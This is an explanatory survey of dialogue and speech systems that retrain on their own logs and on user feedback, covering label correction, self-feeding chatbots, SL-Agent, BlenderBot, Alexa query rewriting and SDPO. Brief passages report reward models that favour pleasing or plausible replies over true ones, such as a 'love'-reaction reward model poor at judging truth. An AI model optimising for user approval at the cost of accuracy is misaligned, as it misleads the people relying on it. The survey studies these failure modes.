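Human labels contain errors too, and a confident tracker can sometimes find them. *A Confidence-based Acquisition Model for Self-supervised Active Learning and Label Correction* (van Niekerk, Geishauser and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that estimates how likely an existing label and the tracker's own prediction are each to be right. The method replaces the label if it looks doubtful and the prediction scores higher. In one dialogue, a user wanted a train that arrived by 21:30, but the annotator had written 21:20. The method gave 21:20 a 1% chance of being right and 21:30 an 83% chance.

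The method needs examples of wrong labels to learn to recognise them. The researchers generate plausible errors from the tracker's own less likely predictions and train a second tracker on them as if they were correct. A label is more likely to be wrong when the two trackers disagree about it.

Correcting a finished dataset in this way raised joint accuracy from 61.6% to 63.3% on a test set with carefully checked labels. A tracker of a different design, trained on the same corrected data, improved from 64.5% to 66.0%. This second tracker was not used to make the corrections, so they must have removed real errors.

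Accuracy depended heavily on when the corrections were made. In one version, annotators supplied answers for the items the tracker was least certain about, and the tracker immediately replaced any answer it rated as doubtful with its own prediction. Joint accuracy fell to 37.3%. Van Niekerk and colleagues explain that the tracker could not yet predict these items, because they had been selected for its uncertainty. In another version, the tracker flagged doubtful answers during collection but replaced them only after it was fully trained, and joint accuracy reached 63.4%.

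The researchers also tried collecting all the human labels without any checks and correcting them afterwards, but this brought no significant improvement. They suspect that by then the tracker had learnt the annotators' habitual mistakes and so no longer flagged them as likely errors.

### Prompts in place of training

Language models have since made it possible to track dialogue state without retraining. *CorrectionLM* (2024) describes a shift from fine-tuning on a few labels to putting labelled examples in a model's prompt, which also lets developers add new slots without retraining. But *STREAM* (2026) found that language models not trained for the task tracked dialogue state substantially less well than those that were. In the same experiments, replacing half of the 2,000 public training dialogues with synthesised ones improved accuracy for all three models tested.

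A model's earlier guesses can mislead it if they appear in its later prompts, even if it never trains on them. In *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied speech models that track a speaker's emotions through a conversation. These systems often include the model's last label in the prompt for the next piece of audio. To isolate the effect of that label, the researchers changed only the supposed previous label for each of 120 recordings, inserting each of six emotions in turn.

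The model named the emotion correctly 72.5% of the time without a previous label. Adding one reduced its accuracy to 30.4% and changed 65.7% of its answers. When the label was wrong, the model adopted it in 71.0% of cases. Five of every six inserted labels were deliberately wrong, so the average overstates the harm to a system whose last guess is usually right. But models given their own previous labels also scored up to 49 points lower than models that judged each piece of audio separately.

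Liu and colleagues tried ten prompts, seven of which explicitly told the models not to use the previous label, and the models still followed a wrong label at least 59.7% of the time. But removing the history altogether would discard useful information. On recordings the models found ambiguous, a correct previous label improved accuracy by 17 to 41 points, depending on the model and dataset.

They have the model judge the audio without the previous label as input, and only then combine the two, using much the same update rule as a restaurant tracker. If the previous label has already influenced the model's judgment of the audio, the rule counts that label twice, just as it overcounts two recognition results that share a misheard vowel.

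None of this changes the model's parameters, so the error need not outlast the conversation. It would persist if the service logged the model's labels and later trained on them, because the log would contain a series of confident, consistent judgements with no sign that each had influenced the next.

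## Chatbots that learn from conversations they judge to have gone well

A chatbot for casual conversation has no slots to fill, so its log cannot be labeled with a goal, but the log does record how people reacted to each thing the bot said. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding" chatbot that uses these reactions to sort its conversations into training data.

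After each message from the user, the bot estimates how satisfied the user is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is above 0.5, the bot saves the user's message as an example of what to say at that point in a conversation, and carries on. If the estimate is lower, the bot apologises, asks what it should have said and saves the answer as a separate kind of example. It then clears its memory of the conversation and asks for a new topic. Developers periodically retrain the bot on everything it has collected.

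### Why the bot imitates the user and not itself

The bot's own responses enter the training data only as context. If they were used as targets, they would be hard labels and could reinforce the bot's mistakes. When the target is the user's reply, a strange remark from the bot can at worst become the context for a sentence written by a person.

Imitating users works for small talk because the bot might say anything a user says. A restaurant booking system that imitated its callers would learn to request tables instead of taking bookings. Hancock and colleagues doubt that imitation would help when the user and the system have different roles, although users' answers to feedback requests would still be usable.

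They tested the bot on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between pairs of crowdworkers getting to know each other. The table shows how often it picked the person's actual reply out of 20 candidates, by the number of human-human examples it started with.

| Added to the human-human examples | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 131,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 44.7% |
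| The bot's own responses, unfiltered (33,000) | 19.3% | – | – | 39.0% |
| The bot's own responses, filtered by satisfaction (32,000) | 22.7% | – | – | 40.4% |
| Replies from satisfied users (60,000) | 35.4% | 37.9% | 40.2% | 45.0% |
| Answers to feedback requests (60,000) | 37.8% | 40.6% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Both kinds of user message (120,000) | 39.7% | 42.0% | 43.3% | 46.3% |

The smallest bot's score fell by 11 points when it trained on its own responses, and the satisfaction filter recovered only 3.4 of those points. Hancock and colleagues also tried to train a classifier to recognise the bot's very best responses. Even with 34,000 rated examples, when the classifier had to find at least a tenth of these responses, no more than 70% of its selections were correct. They explain that complaints resemble one another, whereas recognising a good response is the same task the bot is trying to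 learn.

User messages helped at every level of supervision, but the gain shrank from 9.4 points to 1.6 as the number of human-human examples grew. With 20,000 such examples, adding the 120,000 collected messages helped slightly more than adding another 40,000 human-human examples. Without the satisfaction filter, accuracy from imitating users' replies was 1.2 points lower for the smallest bot and 0.6 points lower for the largest, which would have cancelled the largest bot's gain of 0.3.

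### How well the bot estimates satisfaction

The researchers trained the satisfaction classifier on conversations in which crowdworkers chatted with an early version of the bot and rated each of its responses from 1 to 5. They counted a rating of 1 as dissatisfied and 3 or more as satisfied, and discarded the 2s. With 1,000 of these examples, the number used in the main experiments, the classifier caught 84% of dissatisfied reactions, and 84% of the reactions it flagged were truly dissatisfied. With 40,000 examples, 96% of the flagged reactions were truly dissatisfied, which meant fewer needless apologies, but the classifier still caught only 84% of dissatisfied reactions.

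The classifier uses the user's reaction as well as the bot's response. Hancock and colleagues compared it with a method that asks for feedback whenever the bot is unsure what to say. That method caught 99% of the mistakes, but only 39% of the turns it flagged were mistakes, about what one would get by flagging nearly every turn. Uncertainty is a poor sign of a mistake in small talk because many replies may be equally good.

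These figures give a rough idea of the label precision. If 380 of 1,000 turns left the user dissatisfied, roughly the share the test results imply, the classifier would miss about 61 of them and wrongly flag about 61 others. The bot would imitate 620 user replies, a tenth of them complaints, and make 380 requests for feedback, a sixth of them unnecessary.

### One question, misjudged in each direction

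In one logged conversation, a user asked the bot how old its children were. The bot answered that it was thrilled to have air conditioning again, and the user wrote, "that has nothing to do with what i said". The classifier failed to detect the complaint, and the bot started talking about straightening its hair. Under the collection rule, the complaint then became a training example, which taught the bot that it was a good reply to a remark about air conditioning.

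The design limits the damage because the bot picks each reply from 127,712 sentences in the original human conversations. A bad example can change which sentence it picks but can't add the complaint to the options, a protection that a model writing its own replies would lack.

Now suppose that the bot had answered "nine and eleven" and the user had written, "What? Already?" If the classifier mistook this for a complaint, the bot would not save its good reply as an example to imitate, and would interrupt a pleasant conversation to ask what it should have said. The user might answer, "Nothing, that was fine", and the bot would save that as feedback on the original question. A special marker separates feedback from ordinary replies in training, but both train the same parameters. In the later conversations that Hancock and colleagues published, the bot asks what it could have said "whether i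 messed up or not", which at least invites a satisfied user to offer a usable alternative.

When the bot detects a complaint, the user's answer to its question can supply information that the complaint lacks. "That has nothing to do with what i said" shows only that the bot went wrong, much like a bare "no" to the Let's Go system. An answer such as "you could say they're five and seven" also shows what a suitable reply looks like. On average, 20,000 such answers helped about as much as 60,000 imitated replies. This is surprising because only 53% of a sample were sentences the bot could use unchanged. Others were lists of options or instructions, such as to answer the question about having children. But each answer addressed a mistake the bot had just made.

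### What one retraining showed

Hancock and colleagues compared two bots that each learned from 40,000 feedback answers. For the first, a single version of the bot collected all the answers. For the second, they retrained the bot after 20,000 answers and used the new version to collect the rest. The second bot scored 37.1% and the first 36.7%, a small but statistically significant difference, presumably because the newer answers addressed mistakes the bot was still making. Newer replies from satisfied users did not produce a similar improvement.

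The satisfaction classifier has its own parameters and is trained only on the original human ratings, so retraining the bot doesn't make the classifier more lenient. However, the experiment covers only one retraining, and the users were paid crowdworkers. After many rounds of improvement, a bot might also make subtler mistakes than the ones from which the classifier learned to recognise dissatisfaction.

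### SL-Agent: a judge trained on damaged dialogues

*Toward Self-learning End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) deals with the asymmetrical case, in which a booking system can't simply imitate its users. Its framework, SL-Agent, adds a reward model that scores each of the system's turns in an unlabelled log. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring turns more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

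The reward model is a classifier that learns to tell suitable turns from unsuitable ones. Its suitable examples come from human-labelled dialogues, some with the user's sentence reworded by translating it into another language and back. Zhang and colleagues made the unsuitable ones by damaging the same turns in five ways, based on failures they had found in 200 earlier human-bot conversations:

- repeating the system's previous response
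- substituting a random response
- leaving out part of the requested information
- repeating words within the response
- substituting both a random belief state and a random response

They first trained the reward model on 22,825 dialogues from 17 domains, then on just five labelled dialogues for the new task.

To learn from a logged turn, the dialogue model generates a new belief state and looks up matching entries in the database. The reward model reads the conversation so far, the belief state, the database result and the response, and returns a reward *R* of +1 or −1. Training then minimises

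−*R* × (log P(belief state) + log P(response))

Training with a reward of +1 is the same as ordinary training on the system's own output. A reward of −1 lowers the output's probability without indicating what should replace it.

### Simulated logs and real ones

Zhang and colleagues simulated a change in users' behaviour with four parts of MultiWOZ. For each part, they trained a system on five labelled dialogues and on copies of them with values replaced by others from the database. They then took another 45 dialogues with unfamiliar phrasings and goals, removed the labels, and corrupted some of the responses to imitate a system's mistakes.

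The simulation favours the reward model, because these mistakes come from the same five methods as its training examples. The undamaged responses also came from human agents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results are probably biased, so they repeated the test with 30 real conversations between people and the deployed system. The table shows how often the system answered all of a user's requests correctly.

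| | Attractions | Trains | Hotels | Restaurants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 33.0% | 54.6% | 29.5% | 41.5% | 39.6% |
| Simulated logs, reward model | 40.0% | 61.6% | 39.5% | 44.5% | 46.4% |
| Simulated logs, human scores | 41.0% | 62.9% | 42.5% | 46.0% | 48.1% |
| Real logs, reward model | 36.0% | 60.1% | 33.5% | 45.0% | 43.7% |
| Real logs, human scores | 40.0% | 62.6% | 35.5% | 47.5% | 46.4% |
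| 50 labelled dialogues | 65.0% | 64.7% | 43.5% | 55.5% | 57.2% |

Zhang and colleagues do not report the reward model's accuracy, but the comparison with human scores gives some idea of it. The reward model produced 80% of the average gain from human scores on simulated logs and 59% on real logs. This suggests that a deployed system's mistakes are harder to recognise than artificial ones.

In a further test, crowdworkers held about 100 restaurant conversations with each version of the system. By their judgment, its task success rate rose from 31.8% to 43.1% after self-training on simulated logs. When the system's information also had to match the database, the rate rose less, from 29.5% to 36.2%. So the share of conversations that seemed successful but contained wrong information grew from about 2% to 7%. That is only a handful of conversations, but a judge that rewards plausible turns could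 well cause such an increase.

Even with the reward model, the system still needs human help with new functions. When Zhang and colleagues added questions about delivery and signature dishes, the system's success rate was zero. Ten dialogues corrected by people raised it to 18%, and self-training on 20 real conversations then raised it to 24%.

### When the reward model is wrong

Suppose a user asks for a restaurant that is "nothing too grand", meaning a cheap one. The dialogue model gives "moderate" a 60% chance and "cheap" 40%. When it samples a belief state for training, SL-Agent keeps only the most probable options needed to reach a total of 50%. "Moderate" reaches that total alone, so "cheap" is dropped and the reward model never compares the two.

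The effect of training then depends on how often the reward model accepts the wrong reading. If it accepts "moderate" 85% of the time, the average reward is 0.85 − 0.15, or +0.7, and training makes the mistake more likely. If it accepts "moderate" 10% of the time, the average reward is −0.8, and training shifts probability to other readings. A reward model that accepts right readings even more often than wrong ones can still reinforce the mistake, because the right reading never comes up here.

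The reward model could easily miss a mistake like this. It learned about misunderstandings from randomly substituted belief states, most of which would be much further from the request than this one. The response would also look normal, since the system replaces names and other values with placeholders before scoring it. The user might object in the next message, but the reward model scores the turn without that message.

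In the experiments, weaker reward models reduced the benefit but didn't make the system worse. With the weakest of the six models, the restaurant system's success rate stayed at 41.5%, although it offered a suitable restaurant more often. Zhang and colleagues also ran a second round in the restaurant domain, with 20 new real conversations, and the success rate rose from 44.5% to 52.0%. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the errors the reward model accepts would eventually accumulate.

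### What stays fixed and what the user supplies

Both methods use a frozen labeller, although SL-Agent updates its reward model when people supply corrected dialogues. They differ more in what they take from the user. The self-feeding chatbot uses the user's reaction to decide whether a response worked, and the user's words as the training target. SL-Agent gets new requests from its users, but models both produce and judge the responses. It therefore works without explicit feedback, but ignores some of the best evidence in the log. A later thesis, *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (Zhang, 2025), goes further and trains a language model on its own judgements of whether its answers are true, using only the knowledge the model already has.

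### Feedback from the public

The self-feeding approach relies on users' replies being worth imitating and their reactions being worth trusting. Meta's BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that the company opened to American adults in August 2022, was a harder test of both conditions. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, found that users rated fewer than 5% of its responses. Crowdworkers who reviewed a sample approved of 90% of the responses with a thumbs up, 82% of those with no rating, and about half of those with a thumbs down. Some of the mismatch between users and crowdworkers must be honest disagreement, since people differ on what makes a good reply.

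Crowdworkers rated 66% of the users' messages good, compared with 83% of the bot's, partly because over a quarter of conversations were hostile or contained many offensive messages. When Xu and colleagues added all the human messages to a smaller model's training data, the share of its responses that a reward model rated good fell from 82.9% to 79.0%. They did not filter the messages by user satisfaction, but such a filter would still let through abusive messages written by satisfied users.

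*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) simulated deliberately misleading users. When half the contributors gave wrong labels 80% of the time, the error rate of a classifier for offensive language rose from 4% to 31%. Checking each contributor's whole record as well as each message reduced the error rate to 12%. No filter helped against contributors who submitted only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe. The paper left open whether such errors would compound over repeated training or correct themselves.

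Inferring satisfaction from behaviour brings other problems. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on BlenderBot's logs to predict users' reactions, then used the predictions to choose among 20 possible responses. Choosing the responses most likely to get any reply raised the share of controversial responses from 17% to 24.5%, perhaps because provoked users write back. Choosing those most likely to get a joyful reply of at least five words lowered the share to 8.5%, and human judges preferred these responses to the original bot's. But rewarding responses that please users also introduces bias. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model, trained on "love" reactions to Meta AI, that favoured warm farewells and was poor at telling true statements from false ones.

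Xu and colleagues trained the full BlenderBot model for three rounds on responses that a reward model had labelled good or bad. Crowdworkers' approval rose from 85.3% to 88.7%, then 90.9%, then 94.4%. After the first round, however, the researchers noticed that the reward model was failing to catch repeated phrases and faulty punctuation. They added hand-written rules to catch these and began accepting only labels with a probability above 80%. The later gains therefore came from a reward model that people had inspected and corrected, and they don't show what three rounds with the original reward model would have done.

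## Learning from rephrased requests: query rewriting in Alexa

Many of the millions of people who use Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, repeat or reword a request when it fails. Someone who asks for the band Imagine Dragons and hears "Sorry, I couldn't find maj and dragons" may say the name again more clearly and get the music. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learns from these second attempts. If enough customers follow "play maj and dragons" with "play imagine dragons", Alexa makes that substitution for later customers without telling them.

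The recogniser doesn't change, so it still produces "maj and dragons". A lookup table between the recogniser and the language understanding module makes the substitution, and Amazon updates the table daily.

The evidence on how well this works comes from Amazon, which ran the system. Its researchers used private logs and mostly published relative improvements, so outsiders can't repeat the tests or tell how often requests failed before query rewriting.

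### Sessions as paths through a chain

Ponnusamy and colleagues divided three months of anonymised logs into sessions, with at most 45 seconds between consecutive requests. They replaced each request with Alexa's interpretation of it, so that different wordings of the same request count as one. For example, "play despicable me" becomes a music request with the album name "despicable me".

A session counts as a failure if the customer ends it by interrupting Alexa with a command such as "stop", or gives up after Alexa fails to handle a request. Every other session counts as a success, even if the customer silently puts up with the wrong song.

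Together, the sessions form an absorbing Markov chain. This is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, some of which, here success and failure, are final. The probability of moving from one request to the next is the share of times that customers did so. For a request *s*, the method gives every request *t* that customers reach from it a score:

score of *t* = P(success | *t*) × expected number of visits to *t*, starting from *s*

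The score is the probability that a session starting with *s* ends successfully with *t* as the last request. The request with the highest score becomes the rewrite. If *s* itself has the highest score, Alexa does not rewrite it.

With invented probabilities, a small chain might look like this:

| Request | Success | Failure | Next request |
|---|---|---|---|
| "play maj and dragons" | 10% | 30% | "play imagine dragons" 30%, "play dragons" 20%, "play pop music" 10% |
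| "play dragons" | 20% | 30% | "play imagine dragons" 50% |
| "play imagine dragons" | 90% | 10% | – |
| "play pop music" | 80% | 20% | – |

Of the customers who start with "play maj and dragons", 30% go straight to "play imagine dragons" and another 10% get there through "play dragons". "Play imagine dragons" succeeds 90% of the time, so its score is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. Leaving the request unchanged scores 0.10, "play pop music" 0.08 and "play dragons" 0.04, so "play imagine dragons" becomes the rewrite. Without the rewrite, 58% of these sessions would eventually succeed. With it, 90% should succeed at the first attempt if everyone wanted the band.

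When customers give up and ask for something else, the same arithmetic can score their new request as a correction. If half the customers switched to pop music and only 20% tried the band's name again, pop music would score 0.40 and the band 0.18. Some of Alexa's real rewrites went wrong in similar ways. One turned "play swaggy playlist" into "shuffle my songs", and another replaced Lil Wayne's "carter five" with "carter four". Ponnusamy and colleagues explain that the log may cover a period when a request usually failed and customers settled for a similar song.

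### The test on live customers

Annotators checked 5,679 rewrites and judged 93.4% accurate. Twelve rewrites improved the customer's experience for every one that made it worse. A neural network trained on pairs of failed and successful requests reached only 55.2% accuracy on the same requests, but the comparison favours the chain because it covers only requests that the chain had rewritten.

In an A/B test lasting more than two weeks, the rewrites reduced the defect rate by more than 30%. Three months after release, Ponnusamy and colleagues found 11.8 helpful rewrites for every harmful one. This ratio counts each distinct rewrite once, however many people received it, and only if its failure rate differed significantly from that of the original request. It therefore gives little information about rare requests.

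The system estimates success without human labels by using a separately trained model that detects friction from the customer's words and Alexa's response. A rewrite goes on a blacklist if it causes significantly more friction than the original request. If the model fails to detect some kinds of dissatisfaction, the blacklist won't account for them, and neither will any measurement based on the model. Amazon also had annotators check a sample of requests every week, which could expose such errors.

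### How a good rewrite disappears

Once Alexa uses a rewrite, the rewrite changes the log from which the chain learns. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022) examined the consequences in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*. If the log records only what the customer said, "play maj and dragons" now appears to succeed as spoken, so the chain drops the rewrite. Customers then start rephrasing again, and the chain eventually relearns the rewrite.

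In the worked example, suppose that the rewrite succeeds 90% of the time and nobody rephrases after it. If Alexa has applied it to a share *x* of the logged requests, the scores become:

leaving the request alone: 0.1 + 0.8*x*

"play imagine dragons": 0.36 × (1 − *x*)

The system leaves the request unchanged once *x* passes 22%. With a 90-day log, steady traffic and daily retraining, the rewrite would last 21 days. It would then be absent for 70 days, until the days on which it had worked began to drop out of the log, and the cycle would repeat. These durations depend on the invented probabilities, but Ponnusamy and colleagues describe the same kind of oscillation.

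### How a bad rewrite survives

The system can avoid this problem by recording the rewrite as though the customer had said it. In the log, "play maj and dragons" then leads to "play imagine dragons" and then to success, which preserves the rewrite. But when a rewrite is bad, the chain attributes the failure to the original request. In an example from Ponnusamy and colleagues, the system changes "play la da dee", which works, to "play lady", which doesn't, and the chain then treats "play la da dee" as a request that tends to fail.

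Suppose, in the worked example, that another component of Alexa starts changing "play imagine dragons" to "play dragons". Before this change, customers who asked for the band succeeded 90% of the time. Once every such request in the log includes the rewrite, none leads directly to success, so leaving the request alone scores zero.

Half of these customers ask for Imagine Dragons again, and Alexa makes the same change again. The expected number of visits to "play dragons" is therefore 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., or 2. The score for "play dragons" is 0.2 × 2, or 0.40, so the chain now recommends the bad rewrite. The result is lock-in, because although the log records many dissatisfied customers, the chain counts their dissatisfaction against the request that would have worked.

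In this example, the original request keeps the higher score until the bad rewrite affects about 82% of the logged requests, so a small share of untouched requests is enough to expose the mistake. A customer may also avoid the rewrite by adding detail, as in "play la da dee by cody simpson".

### Weighting each rewrite by its record

Ponnusamy and colleagues' correction puts both accounts of a session into the chain. If Alexa rewrites request *i* as *k* and the session then moves on to *j*, the chain gets links from *i* to *k*, from *k* to *j*, and directly from *i* to *j*. Their weights are:

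- *i* to *k*: α, the estimated probability that rewriting *i* as *k* works better than leaving it alone
- *k* to *j*: β = α^ρ, where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when *j* resembles the rewrite in spelling and sound
- *i* to *j*: γ = 1 − αβ

The chain therefore treats a good rewrite mostly as a step in the session and largely skips a bad one. A similar request after a doubtful rewrite suggests that the rewrite did not capture what the customer wanted, so the similarity measure ρ lowers β in that case.

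Suppose that Alexa has rewritten half the logged "play maj and dragons" requests. If the log doesn't account for rewrites, leaving the request unchanged scores 0.50 and "play imagine dragons" scores 0.18, so the chain drops a good rewrite. With an α of 0.95 and no rephrasing (so β is 1), the scores become about 0.07 and 0.61, and the chain keeps the rewrite. For the bad rewrite, an α of 0.05 means that only one in 20 changes to "play dragons" counts as a step to that request, too few for "play dragons" to get the highest score.

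Estimating α requires some requests that Alexa did not rewrite. If Alexa rewrote every instance of a request for longer than the 90 days the log covers, the log would have no unrewritten instances for comparison. When there is too little data, the method uses the record of similar changes, such as adding an artist's name. Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge that the method has difficulty with rare and highly personal requests.

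They also retrained the original and corrected versions repeatedly on new feedback. The original's F1 score for choosing rewrites fell over time, while the corrected version's rose. This comparison is valuable because the errors they describe appear only when a system learns from a log it has already affected.

The corrected version then ran against the original in an A/B test of nearly six weeks, in six languages and with daily updates. It reduced defects in every language, by between 22.7% (German) and 31.2% (French). The new version also included a method for condensing dialogues of several turns into single requests, so the correction may not account for the whole reduction. In an offline test where both versions had this method, the correction improved a combined measure of precision and recall by 27%.

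The evidence for α comes from a neural model that scores the quality of each interaction, so that model's mistakes carry over into the correction. The model also helped to label the offline test, although people checked those labels too.

The chain can also be slow to respond when a popular rewrite suddenly stops working. If a rewrite had succeeded 90% of the time and then began failing every time, its average over a 90-day log would take 40 days to fall to 50%. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest giving recent sessions more weight. In the meantime, they relied on outside filters that update more often than the chain.

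### Retraining the language understanding module

*A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes using rephrased requests to retrain Alexa's language understanding module instead of changing its input. When a request failed and the customer's rephrasing worked, the failed request was labeled with the interpretation of the rephrasing. A model trained on more than eight million such pairs learned to correct other failures, including those that no customer had rephrased. It chose each new label from the module's own list of likely interpretations.

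Only 14.3% of a sample of failures came from misinterpretation. Others came from speech recognition errors or from bad responses to requests that Alexa had interpreted correctly. Park and colleagues therefore trained a filter to find failures that were predictable from the information available to the module. Of the failures it selected, 39.0% came from misinterpretation, and the rest had other causes or none that annotators could identify. Even so, annotators preferred the new label in 399 of 1,000 cases and the old one in 77.

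About 3% of the training examples had corrected labels. For most of the rest, Park and colleagues kept the module's existing interpretations to avoid sudden changes in its behaviour. The retrained module gave the same results as the old one more than 99% of the time. In 2,000 cases where the two versions differed, annotators preferred the new interpretation in 367 and the old one in 196, and rated most of the others equal.

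An A/B test on more than 100 million live requests gave a more favourable result. Where the two versions differed, the share of requests flagged as defects fell from 72.9% to 42.2%. The two evaluations used different samples of requests, so their results aren't directly comparable. The detector that flagged these defects had also helped create the training labels, so it is safer to rely on the annotators' modest preference.

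One of the retrained module's losses shows how errors might grow. A customer trying out one type of media said, "Play Wings of Fire", and the module searched for the title in another type. Park and colleagues suspect that it had learned to favour the more common type. Weekly updates trained on the resulting conversations might strengthen this preference, or further rephrasings might correct it. Park and colleagues intended the method for weekly use, but their experiments compare the module before and after a single update.

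*Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (2022) describes a similar loop for skill routing, or choosing which application handles a request. The loop frequently updates these choices using an estimate of customer satisfaction.

### Speech recognisers over successive updates

In *ILASR*, Chennupati, Rao and colleagues (2022) studied a longer period, training Alexa's speech recogniser on 180,000 hours of speech from January to June 2021. A larger recogniser, which they left unchanged, transcribed the audio, and no person reviewed the transcripts. The system deleted the audio within about ten minutes.

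The table shows the change in word error rate relative to the starting model, where positive numbers mean improvement. One version trained only on the new machine transcripts, and the other also replayed some older human transcripts.

| Test recordings | Machine transcripts only | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| New words and phrases, 2021 | +24.0% | +20.1% |
| General requests, 2021 | +0.4% | +1.2% |
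| General requests, 2020 | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| General requests, 2018–2019 | −2.6% | −1.2% |
| Messaging, 2018–2019 | −3.4% | −2.8% |

The recogniser learned new vocabulary but became slightly worse at older requests, and replay reduced that loss. Chennupati and colleagues also followed nine monthly updates in 2020. Accuracy on recordings from the first half of the year rose, then slipped as training moved to later months, but it remained better than at the start. They attribute the decline to forgetting. Errors in the machine transcripts might also have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

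Runaway errors were unlikely because the labeller stayed frozen and the system went back to the previous version if an update raised the word error rate on an evaluation set. The results therefore show that a frozen labeller and regular testing can keep errors under control over nine months of updates, but not what would happen without those safeguards.

The larger model had itself learned mostly from machine labels. An earlier recogniser had transcribed 360,000 of its 480,000 hours of training speech, and people had transcribed the rest. The earlier recogniser's mistakes could therefore pass through the larger model to the recogniser in use. Improvements in a labeller carried over only partly to the recogniser trained on its labels. In one comparison, a labeller 8% more accurate than another, in relative terms, produced a recogniser only 3% more accurate.

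Rao, Chennupati and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Self-Learning with Weak Supervision for Speech Recognition*, came closer to pure self-training. Their labeller was the same size as the recogniser it taught, because both had to fit on a customer's device. They compared a frozen labeller with one they updated slowly, using a moving average of its own parameters and the recogniser's. The experiment simulated 3,000 rounds of training on 4,500 hours of speech from the first half of 2021.

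With the frozen labeller, the word error rate rose by 8.2% on general requests and did not improve on new words. With the moving labeller, it rose by 6.1% on general requests but fell by 8.3% on new words. Freezing the labeller was the worse choice here, probably because labels from a model no stronger than the student do little to improve it. Updating the labeller let the labels improve along with the recogniser, but it also let the recogniser's errors re-enter the labels.

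Rao and colleagues got better results when they added feedback, in the form of a score for whether the recogniser had picked out the important parts of a request, such as the song and the artist. The increase in errors on general requests shrank to 1.6%, and the improvement on new words grew to 12.1%. The scores came from another machine system instead of customers' reactions, so the gain from real feedback might be different.

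A customer's next request can also directly help a system transcribe the previous one. In *An Efficient Self-Learning Framework For Interactive Spoken Dialog Systems*, Tulsiani, Chan and colleagues (2024) found that customers repeated or rephrased a request in about 15% of the interactions they analysed. Recognition errors were significantly more common in the requests that customers went on to repeat or rephrase. The researchers built a labeller that could use the conversation before and after each request, and this context reduced its word error rate by close to 10%. Training a recogniser on the labeller's output reduced the recogniser's error rate by nearly 4%, even though it had access to only one request at a time.

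### Newer versions of the loop

In recent work on speech recognition, models still learn errors from the machine labels they are trained on. In a case from *Pseudo2Real* (2025), the labelling model transcribed "said" as "side" because of the speaker's accent, and the recogniser trained on its transcripts made the same mistake on new speech. In *ReHear*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to correct the labels in each round, based on both the transcript and the audio. They report better results than with uncorrected machine labels.

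*IterQR* (2025) describes a query-rewriting loop in a commercial restaurant search service. A language model proposes rewrites, the service tries them on customers, and the rewrites that lead to clicks become training data for the next round. A click on a restaurant that a rewrite brought up is evidence about that rewrite, which avoids some of the confusion in Alexa's log. But customers can click only on what the service shows them, so a restaurant that no rewrite brings up has little chance of entering the training data.

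## Language models that learn from the user's next message

When an Alexa customer rephrased a failed request, the second attempt showed what the first should have been. Users of a chat model more often comment on a long reply than rephrase their request, with messages such as "too formal" or "that code gives an error". Such comments show that something was wrong, but they seldom identify the faulty words or supply better ones. Earlier chatbots used these reactions only to estimate satisfaction. Several methods since 2024 use a language model to extract more information from them, because a model can often correct its reply when given the complaint.

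### One model as both teacher and student

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) introduce Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model to answer as it would have if it had known what the user would say next. Distillation usually means training a small model to imitate a larger one's probabilities. In SDPO, the same model is both teacher and student, and the only difference is that the teacher's prompt also includes the user's next message and an instruction to use it as a guide.

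The teacher doesn't write a new reply. It goes through the reply the user saw, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes how probable each token would have been in the light of the follow-up. The training signal for a token is

log [P(token | conversation, follow-up) / P(token | conversation)]

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the reply. Suppose that a user asks for "somewhere Austrian in the centre for my parents, nothing too grand", and the model suggests a small café and a restaurant called the Imperial. The user answers, "The café sounds right, but the Imperial is far too expensive." If the word "small" had a probability of 0.2 before the follow-up and 0.6 after it, its signal is log 3, or 1.10, and training makes the word more likely. "Imperial" might fall from 0.30 to 0.03, for a signal of −2.30. A single message can therefore reinforce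 one part of a reply and discourage another, which a thumbs down can't do.

Over the whole reply, training minimises

sum over *i* of KL(P(· | *x*, *y* before *i*) ‖ P(· | *x*, *o*, *y* before *i*))

where *x* is the conversation so far, *y* is the reply and *o* is the follow-up. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero when they are equal. Each update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, so the student moves toward the teacher.

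If the follow-up leaves every probability unchanged, the loss is zero and the model learns nothing. The follow-up is evidence from outside the model, but the model's own parameters determine how it interprets that evidence, and each update to the student changes the parameters of the next teacher.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the signal for a whole reply equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term, if users choose their messages according to this reward and the model weighs each message as a perfect Bayesian reasoner would. These assumptions are idealised, and even if they held, the method would optimise for what the user wants, which isn't always what is true.

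### What training on ChatGPT logs achieved

The main experiment used WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat, which is a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. WildFeedback favours conversations in which users complain or ask for changes. Kleine Buening and colleagues dropped conversations with no follow-up, which left 14,000 conversations containing about 50,000 replies followed by another user message. They trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

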